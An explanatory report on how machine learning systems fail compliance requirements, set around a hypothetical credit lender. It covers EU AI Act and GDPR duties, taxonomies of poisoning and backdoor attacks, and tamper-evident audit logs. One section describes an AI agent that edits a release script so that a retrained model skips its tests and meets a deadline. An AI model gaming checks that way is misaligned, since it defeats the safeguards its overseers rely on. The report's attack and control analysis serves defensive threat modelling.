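# Accidental and adversarial causes of compliance failure in machine learning systems

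## What a compliance failure is and what a threat model records

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The result is a model. Banks use models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Organisations that use models must meet requirements about the data they hold, the tests they run and the records they keep. These requirements come from laws, contracts and the organisations' own written policies.

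A compliance failure is a state or event in which a system breaks a requirement that applies to it, or in which the organisation cannot show that the system met the requirement. The cause is accidental if it is an error or omission that nobody intended to produce the failure, and adversarial if it is a deliberate act that produces the failure. A deliberate act may come from an outsider, an employee, a supplier or the audited party (the organisation whose compliance is being checked).

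A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, who or what could make it fail, with what access and at which stage, and which control addresses the failure. A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure. Security engineers usually write threat models about attackers, but the format works equally well for mistakes.

### A lender with three rules

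A hypothetical lender scores applicants for consumer credit with a model it built itself and retrains every month on recent applications and repayments. Its written policy has three rules. First, the lender must delete rejected applications after 180 days. Second, every retrained model must pass a fixed set of tests before it goes live. These tests are a validation gate, a check that data or a model must pass before moving to the next stage. Third, the system must write every decision to an audit log, a record of events that lets someone check later what the system did. Each entry holds an application number, the model version, the score and the outcome.

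If an auditor finds a rejected application from fourteen months ago in one of the lender's databases, the lender has plainly breached its rule. Suppose instead that she finds no old applications, but the lender has no record of when its deletion job ran or which databases it covered. The lender may have followed its rule every day, or somebody may have deleted them the night before she came. She cannot tell which, and the lender's own managers may not be able to either.

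European law treats this missing proof as a failure in its own right. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, an organisation must comply with the data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 11, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires providers to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.

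In practice, the proof is often missing. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but many cannot prove that those policies cover their particular AI systems. Test results can also go unrecorded. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns one of the Act's articles into yes-or-no checks. One check is whether the organisation completed and recorded its robustness test reports, so an organisation whose model passed every test would still fail it if nobody saved the report.

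Missing proof also leaves the cause unclear. If a test report is missing, the test may have been skipped, the file may have been lost, or a manager may have deleted a bad result.

### The legal duties and their dates

The lender's model falls under the AI Act's strict rules for high-risk systems. Point 5(b) of the Act's Annex III, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score. The same point exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so a fraud filter running over the same applications would not be high-risk on this ground. The lender is both a provider, which develops a system and brings it into use under its own name, and a deployer, which uses one, so it has the duties the Act places on each.

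The lender's duties begin with data. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, the official consolidated text, the lender must have practices for managing its training, validation and testing data. These cover where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, and operations such as labelling and cleaning. The data must suit the system's purpose, represent the people it will score well enough, and "to the best extent possible" contain no errors or gaps. Because of that qualifier, a wrong income figure in one record does not by itself put the lender in breach, but having no practice for finding wrong figures probably does.

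The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so a lender decides for itself what a log entry contains. Article 12 also does not require a tamper-evident log, one in which a later reader can detect changes to recorded entries even if nothing prevented them.

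Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition of the Act, sets this duty for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets it for deployers. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

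Six calendar months are 181 to 184 days. If an engineer, for the sake of tidiness, also applied the lender's 180-day deletion job to the decision log, it would delete every entry one to four days too early.

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning (manipulation of the training data set) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training). On a plain reading, neither the lender nor an employee who edits the lender's own logs is a third party, so such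 conduct has to come under the record-keeping duties instead. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies broader legal shortcomings in Article 15, which is a reason not to treat its two paragraphs as a complete classification of causes.

The logging rules require organisations to keep records, but the GDPR's storage-limitation principle lets them keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose makes that necessary. The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased without undue delay on certain grounds, for instance that the organisation no longer needs it. This right has exceptions, including for data that the organisation must keep under a legal obligation. The GDPR sets no general limit in days, so the lender's 180 days is its own judgement of what it needs, and it must be able to defend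 that judgement.

"Retention period" can thus mean either the minimum time an organisation must keep a record or the maximum time it may keep one. The lender has a maximum for applications and a minimum for logs. If its log entries contained the whole application, the two limits would conflict, which is a good reason to log an application number instead. The AI Act also sets a maximum. An organisation that uses sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

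Most of the AI Act duties above are not yet binding. The European Union's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products that EU safety legislation already covers. According to the recitals, the dates moved because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late. The law firm Cooley lists credit among the uses that gained the extra sixteen months.

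Systems in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The recital that explains this rule does not mention retraining, so our lender would want legal advice on whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change. Until December 2027, a skipped test breaks the lender's policy but not Article 15. Keeping an application too long may already break the GDPR.

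### Where things can go wrong in the life cycle

Several parties handle a model during its life, and it changes form along the way. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on governing machine learning, divides that life into six steps: collection, cleaning, training, testing, serving and retirement.

During collection, the lender gathers applications and repayment histories. It usually has no model yet, unless it starts with one pre-trained by somebody else. The records at risk concern provenance, which is the documented origin and history of data, code or a model. For the lender, these records cover who supplied each application, when, and for what purpose. Without them, the lender cannot later find every application that came through a dishonest broker.

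Cleaning turns the raw collection into a data set that a training algorithm can use. Staff remove improperly collected records, fix formats and attach labels such as "repaid" or "defaulted". They also create a second copy of the data, which a deletion job written for the first copy may miss. The record worth protecting at this stage is the list of changes and removals, with the reason for each.

In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the standard rule:

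w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w(t) stands for the weights at step t, L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are on a randomly drawn batch of examples) and η for a chosen step size. Each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. Every example in the batch contributes to the slope ∂L/∂w, so anyone who controls some of the examples partly controls the direction of the step. The assets at this stage are the training set, the weights and the training code. The record lists which version of each went into which model.

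The lender tests the model on holdout data, which are examples it set aside before training. The holdout set, the candidate model and the test report are at risk. Testing usually relies on the assumption that holdout data come from the same distribution as the training data, so if an attacker added records to the collection before the lender split it, the holdout set contains some of them too.

During serving, the model runs on live applications, often in different software from that used for training. The applicants' data, the deployed copy of the model and the decision log are all exposed. The deployed copy may also differ from the one that passed the tests, and only a record linking the two would show whether they are the same.

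Retirement gets the least attention, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues remark. Old weights, backups and training sets remain on disk, and the log entries for the model's last decisions are still early in their six-month retention period. Deleting the applications may not remove everything the model learned from them. The survey describes text models that memorised sensitive data such as credit card numbers and could reveal them when completing a sentence. A small credit scorer may retain far less, but a lender that deletes the applications and keeps its old models should at least check whether those models still hold applicants' data.

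### Five ways the lender could fail

Misconfigured retention is the most mundane example. The deletion job covers the main application database but misses the cleaned copy, so rejected applications stay there past day 180.

In skipped validation, a retrained model goes live without passing its tests. For example, the test program might crash, and the release script might treat the missing error report as a pass.

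Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A loan broker might submit applications for a few hundred invented people who resemble his clients, take out small loans in their names and repay them all promptly. When the lender's model is next retrained, it learns that people like his clients are safe borrowers.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular input pattern or condition, called the trigger, is present. A contractor could train the lender's model to approve anyone who lists a certain employer and requests a certain unusual amount. The model scores every other application normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to catch the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that a backdoor trigger works on any input to which someone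 adds it, whereas generic poisoning causes errors on a particular class of inputs.

Log tampering happens after events are recorded. For example, a manager might edit scores in the log or remove entries after a rejected applicant complains of discrimination. A tamper-evident log would expose these changes, but not a decision that the system never recorded. Such an omission violates completeness, the property that a log contains every event it should.

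These names describe what went wrong without specifying whether anyone intended it, and published classifications differ in how they treat intent. Log entries can disappear by accident because a disk filled up. An engineer who knowingly switches off the tests to meet a deadline is harder to classify, because she intended to skip the tests but did not intend to produce a bad model.

### The fields of a threat model

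To distinguish such cases, a threat model can record eight things about each possible failure: the requirement at stake, the asset, the actor, the actor's intent, the access the actor needs, the stage of the life cycle, the means of detection and the control.

Security engineers use three properties to describe what can happen to an asset. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read it, and is lost if someone steals the lender's applications. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority, and is lost if someone tampers with a log. Availability means that authorised people can get it when they need it, and is lost if nobody can retrieve a log for the auditor. Writers on machine learning often use integrity more broadly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use it to mean the correctness of the system's outputs, which a model can lose without any attacker if the economy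 shifts and last year's repayments stop predicting this year's.

The three properties don't cover every compliance failure. A lender that keeps an application for fourteen months is in breach even if the application stays confidential, unaltered and available, so the requirement needs its own field. The list of assets also needs to be wider. Recital 76 of the AI Act, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, names training data sets, trained models, and a system's digital assets and underlying infrastructure as targets of attack. Logs and test reports would count as digital assets at best, though they matter as much as the model does for compliance.

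An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, as any applicant can. White-box access lets the attacker see the model's weights or its updates during training. Black-box access is enough for some attacks. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues report versions that need only the model's final answer. A stranger could use such an attack on the lender's model to learn that somebody had once applied for credit.

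Both terms describe access to the model alone, but the lender's five failures mostly depend on other kinds of access. The broker needs a way to get records into the training set. The contractor needs access to the training pipeline, although whoever uses the trigger afterwards needs only an application form. The manager needs permission to write to the log store but no access to the model.

For misconfigured retention, the completed fields look like this.

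| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The lender's 180-day deletion rule, and the GDPR's storage limitation behind it |
| Asset | Rejected applications in the cleaned copy of the data |
| Actor | The engineer who maintains the deletion job |
| Intent | None: the engineer did not know about the copy |
| Access | Permission to edit the job's settings; no access to the model |
| Stage | Cleaning, where the copy originates; the breach starts once an application passes 180 days |
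| Detection | A daily search of every data store for rejected applications older than 180 days |
| Control | An inventory that gains an entry with each new copy and tells the job where to delete; a dated report of every run |

The dated report does double duty, since it also supplies the proof that the auditor could not find.

Only one field of the threat model changes if the engineer knew about the copy and left it out of the job on purpose, because older applications make the model more accurate and her bonus depends on accuracy. The requirement, the asset, the access and the stage stay the same, and the records on the disk look the same. The daily search still finds them, but only if she cannot edit the search. The lender therefore needs a second person to run the check, whereas the same engineer could run both the job and the check if the only risk were a mistake.

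## How existing taxonomies classify accidents and attacks

A taxonomy may put the forgetful engineer and the dishonest one in the same class or in different classes, depending on what it sorts by. Some taxonomies sort by intent and list accidents and attacks side by side. Others cover only attacks and sort them by the attacker's goals, knowledge or access. None is specific to compliance failures, so some of the lender's five failures fit better than others.

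### Taxonomies that include accidents

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard (2019), covers intentional and unintentional failures in one document for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. It defines an intentional failure as one that an active adversary causes by trying to subvert the system, whether to get a wrong classification, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

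The list marks whether each of its eleven intentional failures requires the attacker to violate access rights in the traditional technical sense. Seven do not: altering an input to get a wanted answer, doing the same with a physical object, poisoning training data, repurposing a model for another task, and three ways of extracting information by querying a model. The other four do: a provider recovering its customer's training data, tampering with a model while a customer downloads it, a provider planting a backdoor, and ordinary software exploits.

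For poisoning, the reasoning is that the attacker needs no special privileges. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations, so anyone with a Twitter account could influence what it learned. The lender's broker also needs no special privileges. The lender invites applications and he sends some, so no access log will show anything wrong, and stronger passwords would not stop him.

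Siva Kumar and colleagues also mark poisoning as a breach of integrity, meaning an unauthorised change to the system. This is consistent with the "no" on access because permission to supply data doesn't include permission to change the model. The broker may submit applications, but nobody authorised him to change how the lender scores people.

The six unintentional failures are:

- reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want
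- side effects on the system's surroundings
- distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in testing
- natural inputs that happen to fool the model
- common corruptions such as tilted or noisy images
- incomplete testing

Five of these describe a model behaving badly, and the sixth describes a test that could not have predicted that behavior. The list omits clerical and engineering mistakes around the model, such as a deletion job with a missing line. These mistakes could hardly meet the definition, since a deletion job does not produce "formally correct" output from a model.

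Chandrasekaran and colleagues organise failures by harm, and for each risk they describe accidental failures and then adversary-induced ones. Under integrity, the accidental causes include badly prepared training data and changes in the world, and the adversarial ones include poisoning, backdoors and altered inputs. Under privacy, the accidental causes include a model's memorisation of sensitive data, and the adversarial ones include membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training records. This layout suits an investigator, who usually sees the harm first and can then go through both sets of causes.

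Their survey also lists the parties: the end user, the model's owner, its builder, the data collector, the adversary, and a trusted arbitrator such as a regulator. One organisation can hold several roles. The lender owns the model, built it, and collects the data, except for what brokers send in.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a much larger scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), catalogues 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). Where a risk is described in enough detail, the researchers give it three labels. Entity records whether a human or an AI system caused it, intent records whether it was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and timing records whether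 it arises before or after deployment. Each label also has an "other" value for unclear or mixed cases.

Slattery and colleagues could label 1,480 of the risks in this way. They classified 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For the other 30% or so, the source framework did not make intent clear. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Only 13% of the risks arise before deployment, and 62% arise after it.

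The 35–35 tie counts risks listed in frameworks, not actual incidents, so it doesn't show that attacks and accidents are equally common. The repository has no data on likelihood or severity. "Intentional" is also much broader than "attack". A company that automates jobs expects some people to lose work, so that loss counts as intentional even though nobody attacked anything. The low share of risks before deployment is more troubling for the lender, because its poisoned data, planted backdoor and forgotten copy all originate at that stage.

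Two classes of intent are too few for some of the lender's staff. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, use four levels:

- accidental: nobody foresaw the failure or could reasonably have foreseen it
- negligent: nobody foresaw it, but somebody could have, and perhaps should have
- intentional: somebody caused it deliberately but without malice, perhaps expecting a milder result
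- malicious: somebody set out to do harm

The engineer who switches off the tests to meet a deadline now falls under "intentional". The engineer who did not know about the cleaned copy is probably negligent, since she would have found it with a simple inventory. The broker is harder to classify than he seems, because he may not intend any harm if he only wants his commission and expects his clients to repay.

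### Taxonomies of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most detailed classification of attacks. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts each attack by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, knowledge, and capabilities and access.

The broker and the contractor both attack a predictive model during training, and both want wrong outputs, so they share the goal of an integrity violation. They differ in their access to the model and in how much they know about it. The broker knows little, while the contractor may know everything. Identity checks on applicants would hinder the broker but not the contractor, so it helps to record an attacker's capability separately from the goal.

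NIST's index gives every attack an identifier that an auditor can cite. Backdoor poisoning, for example, is NISTAML.023. The broker's attack could be classified as either targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants particular cases to come out wrong, or clean-label poisoning, where the attacker supplies examples but does not falsify their labels. Clean-label poisoning could fit because his invented borrowers did repay, so the label "repaid" is true.

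Vassilev and colleagues state that design and implementation flaws can also cause failures without an adversary, but they place such flaws outside their scope. The index therefore does not include the lender's missed copy.

ATLAS is a public catalogue that describes attacks step by step. It comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Each column is a tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given point, and lists techniques for achieving it. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, lists 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The two new ones are AI Model Access, which ranges from sending queries to having the model's weights, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as building a backdoor.

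ATLAS grew partly out of work that included accidents, but it left them out. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company published an early list of failure modes in 2019, then joined MITRE and eleven other organisations in 2020 to codify the security failures, which led to ATLAS. ATLAS has since expanded quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) recorded 66 techniques in October 2025, and Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a security vendor's page from August 2026, gives 101. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and that much of the new material covers language models and agents.

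Since October 2025, ATLAS has given each technique a maturity grade. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique to work in an academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means that an attacker used it in a real incident. A lender can use the grade to distinguish laboratory results from attacks that have already happened. A similar grade for accidents would be just as useful.

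The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy for AI agents, which are models that take actions through software tools, came out in April 2025 and covered both safety and security failures. Version 2.0, introduced in June 2026 in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, adds seven categories. These include goal hijacking, where an attacker's instructions redirect an agent while appearing to serve its task, and session context contamination, where an attacker plants information early in a session to bias later steps. Another new category is the disclosure of an agent's internal details. An innocent question can prompt this, but Microsoft includes it because attackers exploit what they learn.

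The seven additions lean towards attacks because Microsoft drew its evidence from twelve months of red teaming, in which its staff play the attacker against deployed agents. A red team can discover that an approval step fails when someone floods the approver with requests, but not that the same approver lets an honest mistake through when busy. Microsoft calls the result a threat modelling tool, not a compliance checklist, and tells builders to ask whether each category can occur in their system and which control would catch it.

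### Where the lender's five failures fit

Scott and Yampolskiy's scale can grade any failure but has no categories for kinds of failure. The table below shows how the other six taxonomies classify the lender's failures. The Microsoft row uses the categories from the company's announcement of version 2.0.

| Taxonomy | Misconfigured retention | Skipped validation | Data poisoning | Backdoor | Log tampering |
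|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | No entry | Incomplete testing, in part | Poisoning attack; no access violation | Backdoor; access violation | No entry |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | No entry; memorisation is the nearest accidental privacy failure | No entry, though it can let an accidental integrity failure through | Adversary-induced integrity failure | Adversary-induced integrity failure | No entry |
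| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Out of scope | Out of scope | Targeted or clean-label poisoning | Backdoor poisoning, or model poisoning through a supplier | No entry |
| Slattery and colleagues (MIT) | Human, unintentional; no good match by type of harm | Human; intent depends on which outcome one means | Human, intentional, before deployment; security attack | Human, intentional, before deployment; security attack | Human, intentional, after deployment; no good match by type of harm |
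| Microsoft, version 2.0 | No match | No match, unless an agent's approval step fails | Memory poisoning, for an agent only | Supply chain compromise, for an agent only | No match |
| MITRE ATLAS | No entry | No entry | Persistence, through a poisoned data set | AI Attack Staging, then Persistence | Defense Evasion, as the nearest tactic |

Almost all of these taxonomies cover poisoning and backdoors, but none has a proper category for retention. This is mostly because they describe what can happen to a model or what a model can do, while retention, validation and logging concern the records and procedures around it. A lender that adopted NIST's index as its whole threat model would cover two of its five failures.

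Siva Kumar and colleagues use "incomplete testing" for a system whose developers did not test it in the conditions it will meet. Skipped validation is similar but distinct, because a lender could have excellent, realistic tests and still deploy a model without running them. Better tests would fix incomplete testing, but to prevent skipped validation the lender needs a release script that blocks deployment without a passing report.

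Security engineers have a category for log tampering, but it comes from outside machine learning. MITRE ATT&CK's April 2026 release split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026). Stealth covers attackers who blend in. Defense Impairment covers disabling security tools and altering or deleting logs, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*. ATLAS still had the undivided tactic in its May 2026 release, according to CyberDefenders. Even Defense Impairment assumes an intruder hiding evidence, so it does not quite fit the lender's case, where the manager is an employee.

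The MIT labels for cause are general enough to describe all five failures. "Human, unintentional" applies to the missed copy, but also to any other accident a person causes. Timing is also hard to classify. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that developers now deploy, monitor and retrain in continuous cycles, and a lender that retrains every month is always both before and after a deployment.

Siva Kumar and colleagues call their taxonomy a living document that may be incomplete, and NIST calls its own a starting point, so these gaps are not errors. It would be a mistake, though, to treat a blank cell as a sign of low risk.

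### Negligence that lets an attacker in

Suppose the lender accepts applications from brokers without checking that the applicants exist. An engineer pointed this out two years ago, and nobody acted. Then the broker submits applications for borrowers he invented.

All the attack taxonomies would classify this case as poisoning. They would record the missing identity check, if at all, as a mitigation that the lender lacked. The failure required both the broker's scheme and the lender's inaction, so a single label leaves out one of the causes. Scott and Yampolskiy sometimes assign two labels. They classify the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index dropped about 9% for 36 minutes, as both accidental and malicious, because trading programs were badly prepared for large volumes of strategically placed trades.

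Sources that classify an incident as only an accident or only an attack can disagree, as they do about Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Siva Kumar and colleagues use Tay as an example of a poisoning attack, and CyberDefenders' guide describes coordinated abuse by users. Scott and Yampolskiy classify the same episode as accidental and trace it to the concept and design stages. Both readings are reasonable, since users attacked Tay and Microsoft had built a chatbot that learned from strangers.

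The four-level scale also has no category for the lender's inaction. On this scale, a negligent failure is one nobody foresaw, and an intentional failure is one somebody caused deliberately. The lender's managers foresaw the fraud and did not want it, but they left the channel open anyway, which lawyers call recklessness.

Even without the engineer's warning, the lender could hardly claim that poisoning was unforeseeable. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, tells reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised the training data and its provider, and to ask whether the model trains on user inputs. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies to the lender, an open broker channel might breach it even before any broker exploits the channel.

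The practical answer is to give the threat model two linked entries, one for the missing check and one for the broker. Adding the check keeps out new fake borrowers but doesn't remove those already in the training set. The lender will only look for those if it has recorded that somebody may have put them there on purpose.

### An audited party that falsifies its own evidence

The manager who tampers with the decision log acts deliberately, so the cause is adversarial, but he is an unusual adversary by the standards of these taxonomies. He has none of the goals in Siva Kumar and colleagues' definition, which are to cause a wrong classification, steal a model or obtain private data. He does not interfere with the model, and because he has permission to write to the log store, he may not violate access rights in the technical sense either.

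Chandrasekaran and colleagues define an adversary as any entity that wishes to disrupt some phase of the life cycle. This definition does not cover the manager, who wants no disruption. But their survey also describes owners who make claims about their models and regulators who audit those claims, each pursuing its own interests, and it allows one party to hold two roles. The lender can therefore be both an owner and an adversary that attacks the auditor.

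An auditor therefore needs her own threat model. A lender's security team will list outsiders, suppliers and perhaps dishonest employees as possible attackers, but it is unlikely to list the lender's own management. If the auditor borrows the team's model, she will leave out management too. She needs a model in which the lender is a possible attacker with complete access to its own systems, and in which at least some evidence is kept where the lender cannot change it.

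Falsification can happen by omission, without altering anything. The lender could run its validation gate six times, each time with a different random split of the data, until the model passes, and then file only the sixth report. That report is genuine, and a tamper-evident log of filed reports would show no changes. The auditor needs a complete record of the runs, but she can only insist on one if the lender's policy requires it to record every run. The taxonomies of attacks are of little help here because nobody has attacked a model.

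### An AI agent that breaks a rule with no attacker present

Now suppose the lender has an AI agent handle the monthly release, with instructions to get the new model live by Friday. The test program keeps crashing. The agent edits the release script to skip the tests, and the model goes live on time. No outsider interfered, and nobody at the lender wanted an untested model.

Even when the facts are agreed, the classification of this failure depends on the definition used. It is accidental if only deliberate acts by people count as adversarial. Under the MIT labels, however, an AI system can be the causing entity, and an outcome is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The agent reached its goal by skipping the tests, so "AI, intentional" is the natural label. The MIT repository also has a subdomain for systems that act against their users' goals.

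Reward hacking, as Siva Kumar and colleagues define it, comes close to describing this case. The stated goal was a live model by Friday, but the true goal also required the model to be tested. Their definition covers only systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good results, but it describes the same mismatch between stated and true goals. NIST's index and ATLAS don't cover the case because there is no attacker. Microsoft's goal hijacking category covers similar behaviour, but only where an adversary supplied the instructions.

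That last condition is hard to check afterwards because the edited script looks the same whether the agent improvised or followed a malicious instruction in a document it had read. To tell the difference, the lender needs a record of everything the agent read during the session. The lender also needs to examine its own role, because somebody gave the agent a deadline and permission to edit the release script. Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks arise from the interaction between people and AI systems rather than from either alone.

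Calling the case accidental can lead the lender to choose the wrong control. Controls against mistakes work when nobody is trying to get round them. A warning message is enough for an engineer who forgot to run the tests, because she has no reason to avoid it. An agent working towards a deadline may treat the warning as an obstacle and remove it. Even though the lender has no reason to think the agent is malicious, it should protect the gate as it would against a dishonest employee, by running it on a system that the agent cannot change.

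### Classifying a failure when intent is unknown

A sceptic could say that these distinctions depend on whether anyone intended the failure, which nobody can observe when it is detected. An auditor who finds a gap in a log cannot tell whether the disk was full or a manager deleted entries, and a manager who deleted them will probably blame the disk.

Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that some subjectivity in coding agency is unavoidable, and warn readers not to infer anything about legal definitions from the labels in their taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders can apply their categories reliably. Classifying by intent is difficult even when everyone agrees that there was an attack. Positive Technologies reports that MITRE divided Defense Evasion according to the attacker's intent, and that some techniques ended up in both halves.

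The main reply is that intent changes what an organisation should do. After a mistake, the lender repairs the deletion job and checks that it now covers every copy. After an attack, it has to preserve evidence, cut off access and search for whatever else the same person touched. Who responds also depends on the label. Marshall and colleagues rate targeted poisoning as critical, but they call class membership inference "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and say privacy staff should lead the response. Intent can also affect liability. Keeping an application too long breaches the GDPR whatever the reason, but under Article 83 regulators must consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they decide on a fine.

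The objection holds for the first hours of an investigation and for statistics. It has much less force against threat models, because the lender chooses its controls before anything has gone wrong. The lender only has to list the causes that could produce a failure and check that a control exists for each, without guessing which one occurred. For instance, a log with an off-site copy helps with both the full disk and the dishonest manager, provided the manager cannot edit the copy.

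For an actual incident, the lender should be able to record intent as "unknown", along with the evidence for each possibility, and revise the entry later. Treating a mistake as an attack wastes some days of work, but if the lender treats an attack as a mistake, it may overwrite the evidence while the attacker still has access. Preserving the evidence first takes little effort in either case. Anyone who later counts such incidents should keep the unknowns as a separate group, because forcing them into "accident" or "attack" would put guesses into the totals.

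## What proofs say about audit logs and tampering

An investigator who waits for the evidence before deciding what caused an incident will depend heavily on the audit log. A log can go wrong in five ways, and the manager at our lender could use any of them. Suppose the model scored an applicant at 620 and the lender rejected her, while other people with 610 got loans. She complains of discrimination. The manager could change the score in her entry to 580, or delete the entry. He could insert a manual review that never took place. He could reorder entries so that a rise in the pass mark seems to come before her application, when it really came after. Or, with some foresight, he could have set up the system so that it never recorded such decisions.

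Cryptographers have good ways to make a log tamper-evident, but a proof from October 2026 explains why none of them can show that the log is complete.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Anyone can compute the hash of an entry, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash chain uses such a function to tie each log entry to everything before it:

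h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ x(i))

Here x(i) is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and h(0) is an agreed starting value.

A toy version in which each entry is just a score and h(0) is 0 shows the effect. In place of the hash function, it multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the score and keeps the last three digits. The complainant's entry is number 2.

| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the edit | Recomputed hash |
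|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 620 | 460 | 580 | 420 |
| 3 | 710 | 970 | 710 | 730 |
| 4 | 655 | 725 | 655 | 285 |

If the manager changes only the score, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 420 for entry 2, while the log still contains 460. If he deletes the entry, she gets 550 for the next one instead of 970. Inserting or reordering entries breaks the chain in the same way. (The toy rule itself is useless for security, since a score of 1,620 would give the same hash as 620.)

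Removing entries from the end is an exception. The first three entries still form a valid chain without the fourth, so only someone who has a removed entry or its hash can tell that the log used to be longer.

### Why somebody outside must hold a checkpoint

A more careful manager would change the score and then recompute every later hash, so that the log contains 420, 730 and 285. The chain would then verify, because the hash function is public and no step needs a secret. A digital signature on the log doesn't help if the lender holds the signing key, since the lender can also sign the new chain.

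The defence is a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash kept by someone outside the lender. If the lender sent the hash 725 to its auditor on the evening of the decisions, the manager would need a false history that also ends in 725. With a real hash function, he has no practical way to construct one.

The checkpoint can expose an edit only if it leaves the lender before the edit is made, so the manager can still rewrite today's entries until the checkpoint is sent this evening. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes the same trade-off for logs of AI agents, where more frequent checkpoints shorten the time available for tampering but don't eliminate it.

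Somebody also has to check the log against the checkpoint, because nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines (Crosby and Wallach, 2009, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*). Crosby and Wallach also describe how a log's owner can keep two histories and show each to a different reader. The lender could give its auditor one chain and the complainant's lawyer another, and both would pass verification. To catch this, the people who receive checkpoints must compare them, or the lender must publish each one where everybody sees the same value.

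### Forward integrity

A different approach, called forward integrity, protects old log entries from someone who later takes over the logging machine. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed it in 1997. Their *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) covers the idea more fully and applies it to access logs on machines that suffer break-ins.

The machine attaches a tag to each entry, and only somebody with the current secret key can compute that tag. After each entry, the machine derives the next key from the current one and erases the current one:

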